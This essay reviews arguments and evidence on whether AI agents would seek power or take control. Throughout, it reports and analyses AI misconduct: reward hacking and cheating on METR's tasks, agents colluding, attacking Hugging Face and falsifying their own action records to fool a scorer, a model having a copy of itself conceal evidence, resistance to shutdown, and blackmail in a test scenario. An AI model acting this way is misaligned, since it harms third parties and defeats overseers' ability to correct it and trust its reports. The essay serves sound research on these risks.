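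The measured time horizon then depended mainly on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard practice, gives about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes four properly, fails at three and cheats on three. Its success rate under these three methods is 40%, 57% or 70% respectively, so tasks of that length could be beyond its time horizon or well within it, depending on the method. METR does not consider any of its three figures robust.

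These results support one claim that Cohen and colleagues' argument depends on, that ordinary training can produce a system that raises its score at the expense of the task. They don't show that the system wants reward. Nobody was training GPT-5.6 Sol during METR's tests, so cheating could not have earned it any reward. It may have been trying to pass the tests, or it may have been following various habits that happened to earn reward in training.

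Another possible explanation is that the model misunderstood what was allowed. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A model might well think it was allowed to use a bug that nobody had mentioned, but this is less plausible when the task explicitly ruled out what it did. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges instances of cheating in its system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks.

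### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI, an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

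Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible because the flaw they had to exploit couldn't be exploited.

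Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI's scoring would have accepted those flags. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent most of the following days trying to get around this check, which did not exist. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to find records of other runs that might show how the scorer worked.

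Wijk and colleagues conclude that learning how to trick the scorer seems to have mattered more in the attack than finding answers to the benchmark, since many of the agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible. The first accounts differed, with Fortune (2026) reporting in July that the models were looking for answers that would let them pass.

The agents may simply have been trying too hard to do what people had asked. OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A reader of an investigator's article, first published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, similarly suggested that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator can all help a system that is trying very hard to complete its task.

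This explanation is probably right about malice, but it doesn't quite fit what the agents did. They couldn't complete the task as intended, and they already had the flag. They kept going because they thought the scorer would reject it, so they were trying to get a pass. Even if the reader is right, the agents pursued useful means that nobody had asked them to pursue, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and that prediction didn't require malice.

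The attack supports the first two of Cohen's assumptions more directly than any earlier evidence. The agents formed hypotheses about what determined their score and ran experiments to test them. They also distinguished between using the intended flaw and making it look to the scorer as if they had used it. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of it. Whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But they were wrong about how OpenAI scored them, and they hadn't found a general way to trick the scorer by the end of the period investigated.

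Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit an agent that wants only its own reward. A number of them volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. The recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and in one message argued that an agent had no score left to lose. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and its experiment would ruin that chance but raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The expected number of passes falls by 0.01 from the agent's own loss and rises by 3 from the others' gains. Volunteering therefore makes sense for an agent that cares about how many of them pass, or that likes to help its peers, as Wijk and colleagues think these agents did.

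Cohen expected advanced AIs to cooperate with one another because each would gain from it, but many of these agents cooperated even when they would not gain. This weakens the hope that advanced AIs would hold one another back. However, the agents came from only a few models made by one company, so their behaviour is weak evidence about AIs with different designs and owners.

The incident also bears on GPT-4o's good answers to Thorstad's moral questions, because knowing that the attack was wrong did little to stop the agents at OpenAI. They realised that it was unethical and outside the scope of their tasks, yet of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

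We should be careful about generalising from this. The benchmark asked the agents to break into software, so breaking into something else may have been less of a departure from their task. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 were a small minority, and the 90% covers only those that had already spent hours among others looking for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they say are often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

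Cohen expects few warnings before a takeover. There were plenty of warnings in this case, but these agents were not advanced enough for his argument to apply. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. So even if weaker systems give warnings, people may not respond in time.

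### Telling a model to switch itself off

The best-known tests of whether models resist shutdown come from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the most comprehensive version, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, each model received a message that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so 88% to 95% of the time.

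With an instruction to comply with shutdown, the figure dropped to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer instruction left Grok 4 at 67%. Its figure fell to 2% only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, they built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted anything other than running the command immediately, even a brief look around first, as a failure to comply, so we can't compare their percentages directly with Palisade's.

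| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | How often it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message arrived | 7% |
| It might get such a message, and must allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only once it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The clearer instructions also removed all resistance from o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. In 89% of the cases where Gemini resisted after an advance warning, its written reasoning discussed whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. An AI judge made this count, and people checked some of its work. Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does, though it doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival.

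No failures in 1,000 runs is a good result, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs. At that rate, a model that received a million shutdown requests would refuse about 3,000 of them. Google DeepMind accepts that resistance could reappear with more runs or in a modified test. It also tried Palisade's clarified prompts, which worked less well than its own.

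Commenters on the Google DeepMind post disagreed about what would count as evidence for instrumental convergence. One argued that a model resisting shutdown to finish its maths was doing what the theory predicts, and that developers can't write a special instruction for every useful but unwanted action. Another distinguished this resistance, which depends on the task, from a general tendency towards self-preservation that training might instil, and thought the tests provided little evidence of the latter.

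The first commenter is right about the theory, which doesn't require a wish to survive. An instruction to put shutdown first can outweigh the benefit of staying on, as the penalty for obstructing staff did for the hospital robot. So Google DeepMind's explanation is compatible with instrumental convergence.

But the last row of the table shows that Gemini, o3 and o4-mini always complied with shutdown once they had finished their maths. This is evidence against the stronger claim that they behave like the agent in the shutdown theorem, which has an unlimited future and so would have as much reason to stay on after finishing as before. We would expect the models' behaviour from an agent whose goal ends with the task, but Krakovna and Kramár's assumption that training picks a goal at random from a vast set gives no reason to expect it.

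Thorstad grants that some models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future models probably will too unless people intervene. But he denies that the evidence shows models would resist shutdown when staying on would cause an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons: nothing harmful was at stake in Palisade's test, the test was a single study of a single task, the resistance was largely confined to Grok 4, and clearer instructions can remove it.

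The first reason is the strongest, because a model that works around a shutdown message to finish some sums might behave quite differently if people's lives depended on its stopping. The third is weaker than it looks, because Grok 4 stands out only when the instructions mention shutdown. When they didn't, three of the most capable models tested resisted about nine times in ten, so an operator who hadn't mentioned it would have had trouble stopping any of them.

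### Stories about apes and stories about models

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on scheming AI is repeating mistakes from the 1970s, when several psychologists believed they were teaching apes to use human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then Herb Terrace filmed his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs. Nim's longest sentence used 16 signs to beg for an orange. Summerfield and his colleagues work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

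They argue that too much of the evidence is anecdotal, that many studies have no hypothesis or adequate control condition, that it is often unclear what would count as scheming, and that researchers describe their results in language that suggests more intention than they have shown. One widely repeated story is that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to them by claiming to be blind. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had to browse the web on the model's behalf.

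The criticism about controls also applies to the shutdown tests. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model told to answer as many questions as possible and also to shut itself down has two conflicting instructions. A model told to recommend one dessert and informed that another was better might waver in the same way, and nobody would take that as evidence of a threat to humanity. Google DeepMind's last condition removed the conflict, which is the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues were asking for, and the resistance disappeared.

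Summerfield and colleagues are also sceptical of an experiment in which Claude 4 discovered from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair. They note that the experimenters had deliberately closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal, which makes the result a poor guide to how often models would resort to blackmail in ordinary use. But a reader of the Google DeepMind post pointed to a variant with no assigned goal, in which most models still resorted to blackmail. Conflicting instructions can't explain that result, although the contrived story still might.

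Their criticisms don't all apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which took place a year after their paper. No researcher wrote a scenario in which crime was the only way out, and the agents broke into a real company. But an incident has no control group, and it is hard to establish motives from a model's written reasoning, because researchers disagree about whether that reasoning reflects what produced the model's behaviour. Wijk and colleagues rely partly on such reasoning. Their conclusion about the scorer is more convincing because the agents' actions also support it. The agents carried on for days after they had the flag.

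Excitement about ape language ended with the explanation that Nim had no grasp of grammar and signed whatever was likely to bring the treat, which Summerfield and colleagues compare to exploiting loopholes in a reward. Evidence that an AI has no secret plans and just does whatever brings a high score would likewise be a reason to doubt that it is a schemer, but that behavior is what Cohen is worried about.

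### Consistent mistakes and random ones

The formal arguments assume that an agent pursues a goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, test whether models' failures look like that. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance.

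Suppose the hospital robot should stop beside a bed, but on each of four trips it stops 3 metres too far. The bias is 3, the variance is 0 and the error is 9, so the incoherence is 0. If it instead stops 3 metres too far twice and 3 metres short twice, its average stopping point is correct, so the bias is 0, the variance is 9 and the incoherence is 1. The first pattern might occur because the robot is aiming at the wrong bed, and the second because it has poor brakes.

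Hägele and colleagues usually asked models the same question at least 30 times. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because those questions were harder, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question.

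As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, networks of different sizes were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

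They conclude that future AIs may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, takeover is less likely, because it would require a long series of actions toward the same goal.

One problem is that incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a better model reduces the total error from 10 to 1 and the variance from 4 to 0.6. Its incoherence rises from 40% to 60%, although it behaves more predictably than the old one. A model could be more incoherent by this measure and still be much better at carrying out a plan.

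A more important problem is that the tasks had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues believe that none of the tasks involved a meaningful mistake in what the training rewarded. They worry that when training does reward the wrong thing, bias will come to dominate as models improve. Cohen's argument is about this situation, so their experiments don't test it. They say that the results make research on badly specified goals *more* important.

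They also found that averaging several answers reduces variance without affecting bias. With ten answers, the variance falls to about a tenth. They doubt that this would work for agents in the real world, which often can't undo an action and try again. But the agents at OpenAI may have found a partial substitute for averaging. Although individual agents were often incoherent, and some crashed or got into conflicts over shared equipment, as a group they reproduced one another's results, divided up the work and kept pursuing the scorer for several days. We can't conclude that a large group of models will be as incoherent as a single one.

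### Efforts that end with the test

The agents at OpenAI did much of what Cohen describes. They looked for what determined their score and tried to interfere with it, and they attacked another company to learn more. Unlike Cohen's agent, they don't seem to have tried to secure a high score permanently. Activity fell sharply after about four days of messages, once many of the runs had ended. No experiment or incident described here shows an agent gathering resources without limit to protect its reward.

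Such behaviour was absent partly because none of these agents had much opportunity for it. Each had a single task and a limited budget, so even a pure reward-seeker would have had little reason to plan far into the future. Its absence is therefore only weak evidence about agents with longer tasks and more freedom. The shutdown tests have a similar limitation, since Gemini had nothing more to gain after submitting its answers.

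OpenAI told METR about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Because the model did such things fairly openly and OpenAI noticed, METR thinks OpenAI would probably also have noticed anything worse, such as systematic power-seeking. The attack on Hugging Face came less than three weeks later, after warning signs that OpenAI had missed. This makes METR's reassurance less comforting but doesn't refute it, because METR's claim was about detecting bad tendencies, not preventing harm.

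OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) treats the model as High in capability for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, but below the High threshold for improving AI systems. These ratings describe what a model could do, so a weak model can get a low rating even if its aims are bad. METR regards limited ability as the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control for now. It concentrated on measuring what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, and expects the model's aims to matter more as capabilities improve.

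METR also warns that it might become more worried if future models show much less misbehavior, because training may have taught them to avoid detection. It had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and it says that a test before release can't settle whether models are hiding misbehavior without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

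## How authors state the likelihood, and the sums behind the numbers

We can't work out from the theorems or the tests how often future agents would try to take control, so anyone who calls such attempts likely must add their own judgement. Some authors express that judgement with a word such as "tend" or "likely", and others give a percentage.

### What the words claim

Bostrom wrote that certain instrumental goals are "likely to be pursued" by many intelligent agents. His argument supports the claim that these goals would be useful for most final goals, and he inferred from this that many agents would probably pursue them. Turner and colleagues wrote that optimal policies "tend to" seek power, which most readers would take to mean that they usually do. Their theorem is about most possible goals, where "most" can include an even split, and it gives no probability for any agent that somebody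 builds. Krakovna and Kramár were more careful when they wrote that power-seeking "can be probable", because they showed that it is likely if six assumptions hold.

Tarsney's wording is weaker than his strongest theorem. He proves that an agent with randomly drawn goals will choose the more powerful of two positions with probability 1 if that position gives it more control over every outcome. Yet he finds only "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. The two are consistent because the cautious phrase is about the agents we might actually meet, but this means we can't judge how strong a proof is from how confident its author sounds.

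### How one conclusion lost its conditions

The abstract of the 2022 paper on reward begins its main claim with "Given a few assumptions, we argue" and says an agent "may conclude" that the sending of the reward was what pleased people. Cohen then said publicly that "an existential catastrophe is not just possible, but likely". He began that sentence with "Under the conditions we have identified", so he was claiming that catastrophe is likely if the assumptions hold. Without those words, the sentence becomes a claim about overall probability.

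Several news sites left out the conditions. Felton (2022), in *Google Deepmind Scientist Warns AI Existential Catastrophe "Not Just Possible, But Likely"*, put the quotation under the headline but started it after the conditions. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, wrote in its headline that AI "Will Eliminate Humanity", although its opening lines, reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*, included the word "likely". Others kept the conditions in the article but not in the headline. BroBible's *Oxford And Google Deepmind Researchers Claim AI Will ‘Likely’ Eliminate Humanity* quoted Cohen's sentence in full, and Futurism's *We're Doomed* included the phrase "If these assumptions hold true".

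Journalists were only partly to blame. Cohen and Hutter's article in The Conversation, which The Decoder republished, states near the beginning that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". Only later does it add the condition that the agent "satisfies a handful of plausible assumptions". The University of Oxford summary describes the competition for energy as "subject to two assumptions", but that sentence omits the assumptions that lead the agent to tamper.

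Cohen and Hutter admit that their argument may start to feel like a lot of assumptions, and ask readers to notice how plausible each one is. But six assumptions can each be plausible and still be unlikely to all be true. If each has a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all six are true is about 53%. If each has an 80% chance, the chance that all six are true is about 26%.

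Many of the headlines also mentioned DeepMind, because the paper listed it among Hutter's affiliations. According to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, the company called this an error, said it "was not involved in this work", and asked Motherboard to remove its name. Cohen asked for a similar correction. Motherboard replied that it changes headlines only to correct factual errors. DeepMind declined to comment on whether it agreed with the paper, so neither its statement nor Hutter's job there is evidence about whether the argument is right.

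Cohen also called the conclusion "much stronger than that of any previous publication". In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he calls the paper the only peer-reviewed argument that an AI catastrophe is likely, and says professional computer scientists have certified it as valid. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its assumptions, so a reviewer can confirm validity without believing the assumptions are true of any system people will build.

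### Five ways to survive

In the essay, Cohen tries to turn the conditional conclusion into an overall probability. He wrote it for a prize offered by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organization, which asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe if somebody deployed artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. He took the question to cover a catastrophe at any later date. He lists five ways humanity might survive and gives each a probability he considers generous.

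| How humanity survives | Cohen's generous figure |
|---|---|
| Governments outlaw dangerous agents and enforce the law | 20% |
| A smaller group stops everyone, using conventional weapons, spyware or less advanced AI | 15% |
| A smaller group stops everyone, using a very advanced AI that breaks one of the six assumptions | 13% |
| Hardly anyone runs such agents carelessly, even though it is legal | 3% |
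| People do run them carelessly, but every such agent happens to break an assumption | 10% |
| Total | 61% |

If the chance of survival is at most 61%, the chance of catastrophe is at least 39%. These figures are the highest Cohen was willing to defend against someone more optimistic, and he warns readers not to mistake them for his real opinions.

By adding the figures, he assumes that no two of the five would ever happen together. This too is generous, because any overlap would make the total chance of survival smaller. If the five were independent of one another, the chance that none of them happened would be

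0.80 × 0.85 × 0.87 × 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.52,

so the probability of catastrophe would be 52% rather than 39%. An anonymous-sounding worry about sums like this, set out in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, is that anyone can make an event look probable by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating each. In Cohen's sum the event is survival, so this bias would count against his own conclusion.

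The arithmetic is sound, but the result is a minimum only if the list is complete and none of its probabilities is too low. Cohen also assumes that we would certainly die if none of the five happened, whereas the paper concludes only that we probably would. If people had a 10% chance of surviving even then, the 39% would fall to about 35%.

The last entry matters most for the formal argument, because it is the chance that the argument doesn't apply to any of the agents people carelessly build. If we raise it from 10% to 40%, the chances of survival add up to 91% and the minimum risk drops to 9%. The actual risk could be higher, and would be about 34% if the five entries were independent. But Cohen could no longer claim to have shown that it is above 35%, which was the purpose of the essay.

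He chose a low figure because a single agent that broke none of the assumptions would be enough to kill us. Suppose people build 50 such agents, each with a 90% chance of breaking an assumption. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 50 break one is only about 0.5%. But the chances may well not be independent. If ordinary training hardly ever produces an agent that pursues reward, as Turner suspects, the argument would fail for nearly all of them for the same reason. Giving that a 40% chance wouldn't be an obvious mistake, and nothing in the 2022 paper shows that this estimate is wrong.

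A reader could also dispute the 3% entry, which includes the possibility that progress stops before anyone builds an AI capable of taking over the world. A reader who raised it to 20% would lower the minimum to 22% without questioning any of the six assumptions.

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, entered the same contest with a best estimate of about 1.6%. He argues that averages are misleading when our uncertainty about each step spans several orders of magnitude, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Suppose a catastrophe requires two things, each equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance. The risk is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, depending on which world we are in. It is below 10% in three cases out of four, but the average is 25%, and someone who can't tell which world they are in should use the average. So even if Bates is right that we probably live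 in a low-risk world, the overall probability of catastrophe could be much higher than the risk in that world.

### Six premises multiplied together

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first released in 2021, Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to be true for a particular kind of catastrophe to happen by 2070, rather than adding up ways to survive. He has in mind systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help with those plans.

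Each of his figures is a conditional probability, which means that it assumes all the earlier premises are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
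5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The first three premises together have a probability of about 21%. Including the fourth lowers it to 13.5%, the fifth to 5.4% and the last to 5.1%. Carlsmith rounded this to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for similar scenarios that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

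Small changes to the figures can double the answer. Changing the first five to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 raises the product to 10.4%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He offered numbers mainly because "significant risk" could mean almost anything, and numbers at least let people see where they disagree.

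The theorems bear mostly on the third and fourth premises. Carlsmith tried not to rely on the idea that AI systems maximise a utility function, so he didn't need the theorems to be right about real systems. Proving the fourth premise outright would still raise his estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%, and proving the third as well would raise it to about 20%. The remaining uncertainty is about what people will build, whether they will react to early disasters, and whether they will be able to regain control.

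### Whether multiplying makes risks look too small

In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky describes one way such calculations can go wrong. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave each a 50% chance, which makes the probability of the nomination about 1.6%. After Trump had passed four of the stages, the same figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

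*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), by Jeff Kaufman, discusses Yudkowsky's diagnosis that Silver probably didn't imagine how his own opinion would change as Trump kept winning. Suppose we think a candidate facing six stages is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each one, or weak, with a 10% chance. Judged separately, each stage has a 50% chance of being passed. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong, and will probably pass the rest. The probability of passing all six is therefore about 27%, roughly 17 times the 1.6% we get by multiplying six 50% chances together.

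It is easy to make the same mistake with AI by treating the stages of an argument as independent. If systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, people have presumably been bad at noticing and fixing problems, and we should expect the same at the next stage. Cohen avoided this mistake in one part of his essay. He gave each of a dozen or so countries its own chance of being covered by a ban on dangerous agents, or at least of not attracting anyone who could build them. If these chances were independent, their product would be about 0.1%. But he put the chance of a ban everywhere that mattered at 30%, because he hoped countries would follow one another.

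Carlsmith lists three versions of the objection. People may not fully assume the earlier premises are true when they judge a later one. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the answer. And the conclusion might be true even if some premises are false. He accepts the last point, which makes his 5% a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. To check the other two, he restates the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. He was already used to thinking in terms of six premises, so the check isn't independent. He also points out that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

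Nate Soares, who helped prove the theorems about taking resources, used the three-premise version in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and thought this was a bit low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith got 5% from the same three premises, so the number of premises can't explain most of the gap between their estimates.

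The gap between Soares and Carlsmith comes largely from what they expect AI to be able to do. Soares thinks that a system with deep enough understanding could wipe out humanity very quickly, for example by designing tiny machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's blood. He also expects such abilities to arrive suddenly, because having 90% of the knowledge needed to build the machines doesn't make them 90% as effective. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes could barely fly and then improved gradually. A theorem about which goals favour gathering resources doesn't help us choose between these views.

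### The reviewers and the superforecasters

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, asked other people to assign their own probabilities to his premises. Of twelve early reviewers, seven, including Tarsney and Thorstad, arrived at an overall probability below 5%, and five arrived at a higher one.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, to assess the same premises. They first worked alone, then challenged one another's views, and last updated their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

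| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Tarsney | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 55% | 75% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Much harder to make safe | 40% | 58% | 50% | 0.1% |
| A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| Humanity loses power for good | 40% | 5% | 50% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 80% | 98% |
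| All six | 5% | 1% | 3.5% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, including how hard it will be to build systems that don't seek power, but more optimistic about what happens afterwards. Most of the difference comes from the fifth premise, because they thought even very damaging misbehaviour would almost never end in permanent loss of control. They also gave only a 40% chance that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that as largely a question of ethics, where a good record of forecasting elections or wars matters less.

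Their figures for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but they directly estimated a 1% chance that all six are true. The gap could come from the multiple-stage fallacy or from using medians. Suppose three forecasters give two premises 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and these medians multiply to 1%, yet two of the three forecasters put the overall probability at 9%.

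Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly in response. He didn't find the written arguments persuasive, was unsure how far to trust superforecasters about events decades away, and had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers. He accepted that he had to lower it a little, since he would have become more confident if the superforecasters had agreed with him.

Thorstad's figure of about one in five million depends mainly on the 0.1% and the 0.5%. In his review he was sceptical that people would lose power permanently, and he asked for a more positive argument that agents would pursue whatever was useful to them. That request is reasonable, and he has since shown in detail why the usual arguments don't meet it. But to justify 0.1%, he would also need strong evidence that such systems will be easy to make safe, and his remarks on language models' grasp of morality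 don't seem strong enough.

The philosophers Tarsney and Thorstad have both studied the theorems closely, and both think the theorems give limited support to the argument for catastrophe. Yet Tarsney's estimate in his review was more than 100,000 times as high as Thorstad's, and most of that difference did not come from disagreement about the mathematics.

### What forecasters were asked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI and other dangers, from June to October 2022. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of all people within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert predicted a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster predicted 9% and 1%.

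The estimates for AI alone are easy to confuse, because each answers a different question.

| Who | Question | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Experts, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 | More than 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | All six of Carlsmith's premises are true by 2070 | 1% |
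| Superforecasters, 2023 | AGI that is out of control causes an existential catastrophe by 2200, if somebody builds AGI by 2070 | 6% |
| Cohen | AI causes an existential catastrophe at any time, if somebody deploys AGI by 2070 | At least 39% |

The tournament's question was about deaths rather than control. An AI could take permanent control without killing a tenth of humanity, and a disaster that killed that many people might leave the survivors in charge. The last two rows are conditional on AGI, so we can't compare them directly with the others. The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance. Multiplying by that turns their 6% into 2.4% and Cohen's minimum of 39% into about 16%. These results leave out any risk from AGI that arrives after 2070.

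All these figures are at least three years old, so the forecasters who produced them hadn't seen the agents that attacked Hugging Face or any other 2026 system. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. Experts on a danger may have chosen their field because they were already worried about it. Carlsmith says he has a similar problem, because most of the people he discusses AI risk with are friends and colleagues who share his concern.

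It is even harder to find out which arguments the forecasters relied on. Thorstad notes that leading AI researchers have signed public statements about existential risk and many express sympathy for such claims in surveys. But a researcher can sign a statement because of a theorem, a worrying experiment, or a general feeling that building something smarter than humans is unwise.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together forecasters who were worried about AI and forecasters who weren't, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. For the worried group, these were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while for the sceptics they were about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The two groups also disagreed less about the distant future than about the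 next few decades. A better theorem about reward functions would settle few of these questions. The sceptics now have the attack on Hugging Face to consider, though they could fairly reply that agents trying to pass a test for a few days aren't yet a demonstration of AI seeking lasting power.

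## Whether caution requires the risk to be likely

The estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from about one in five million to more than three in four, and governments can't wait for forecasters to agree. A hospital keeps a backup generator even though the power will almost certainly stay on tonight, because the generator costs little compared with the harm a power cut could do to patients. If the same reasoning applies to AI, caution could be sensible even if none of the arguments shows that catastrophe is likely.

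Whether caution is justified depends on three questions that people often confuse: whether an AI agent could take lasting control, how likely that is, and whether a particular measure would make it less likely. *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out…* (Royle, 2026) reports that the executive called the odds of human extinction "not zero", which answers only the first question. Odds of one in a billion and one in two are both "not zero", but they would justify very different policies.

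### Strong measures and strong arguments

Thorstad points out that concern about existential risk from AI has already had large effects on policy and funding. The British government convened a summit on the risk in 2023, the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million to fund work on it, and the California legislature passed a bill aimed largely at it. He thinks concern on this scale needs "a correspondingly strong argument", and that the argument from power-seeking isn't one.

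He says his criticisms make it more urgent to find better support for the concern, and he doesn't conclude that governments should do nothing. He also says that doubts about such speculative threats may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. That seems right, because money spent on one problem isn't available for another, but how strong an argument needs to be also depends on what it is used to justify. A law against building certain systems could cost companies and their customers a great deal, so it needs a stronger argument than a summit, which commits a government to very little.

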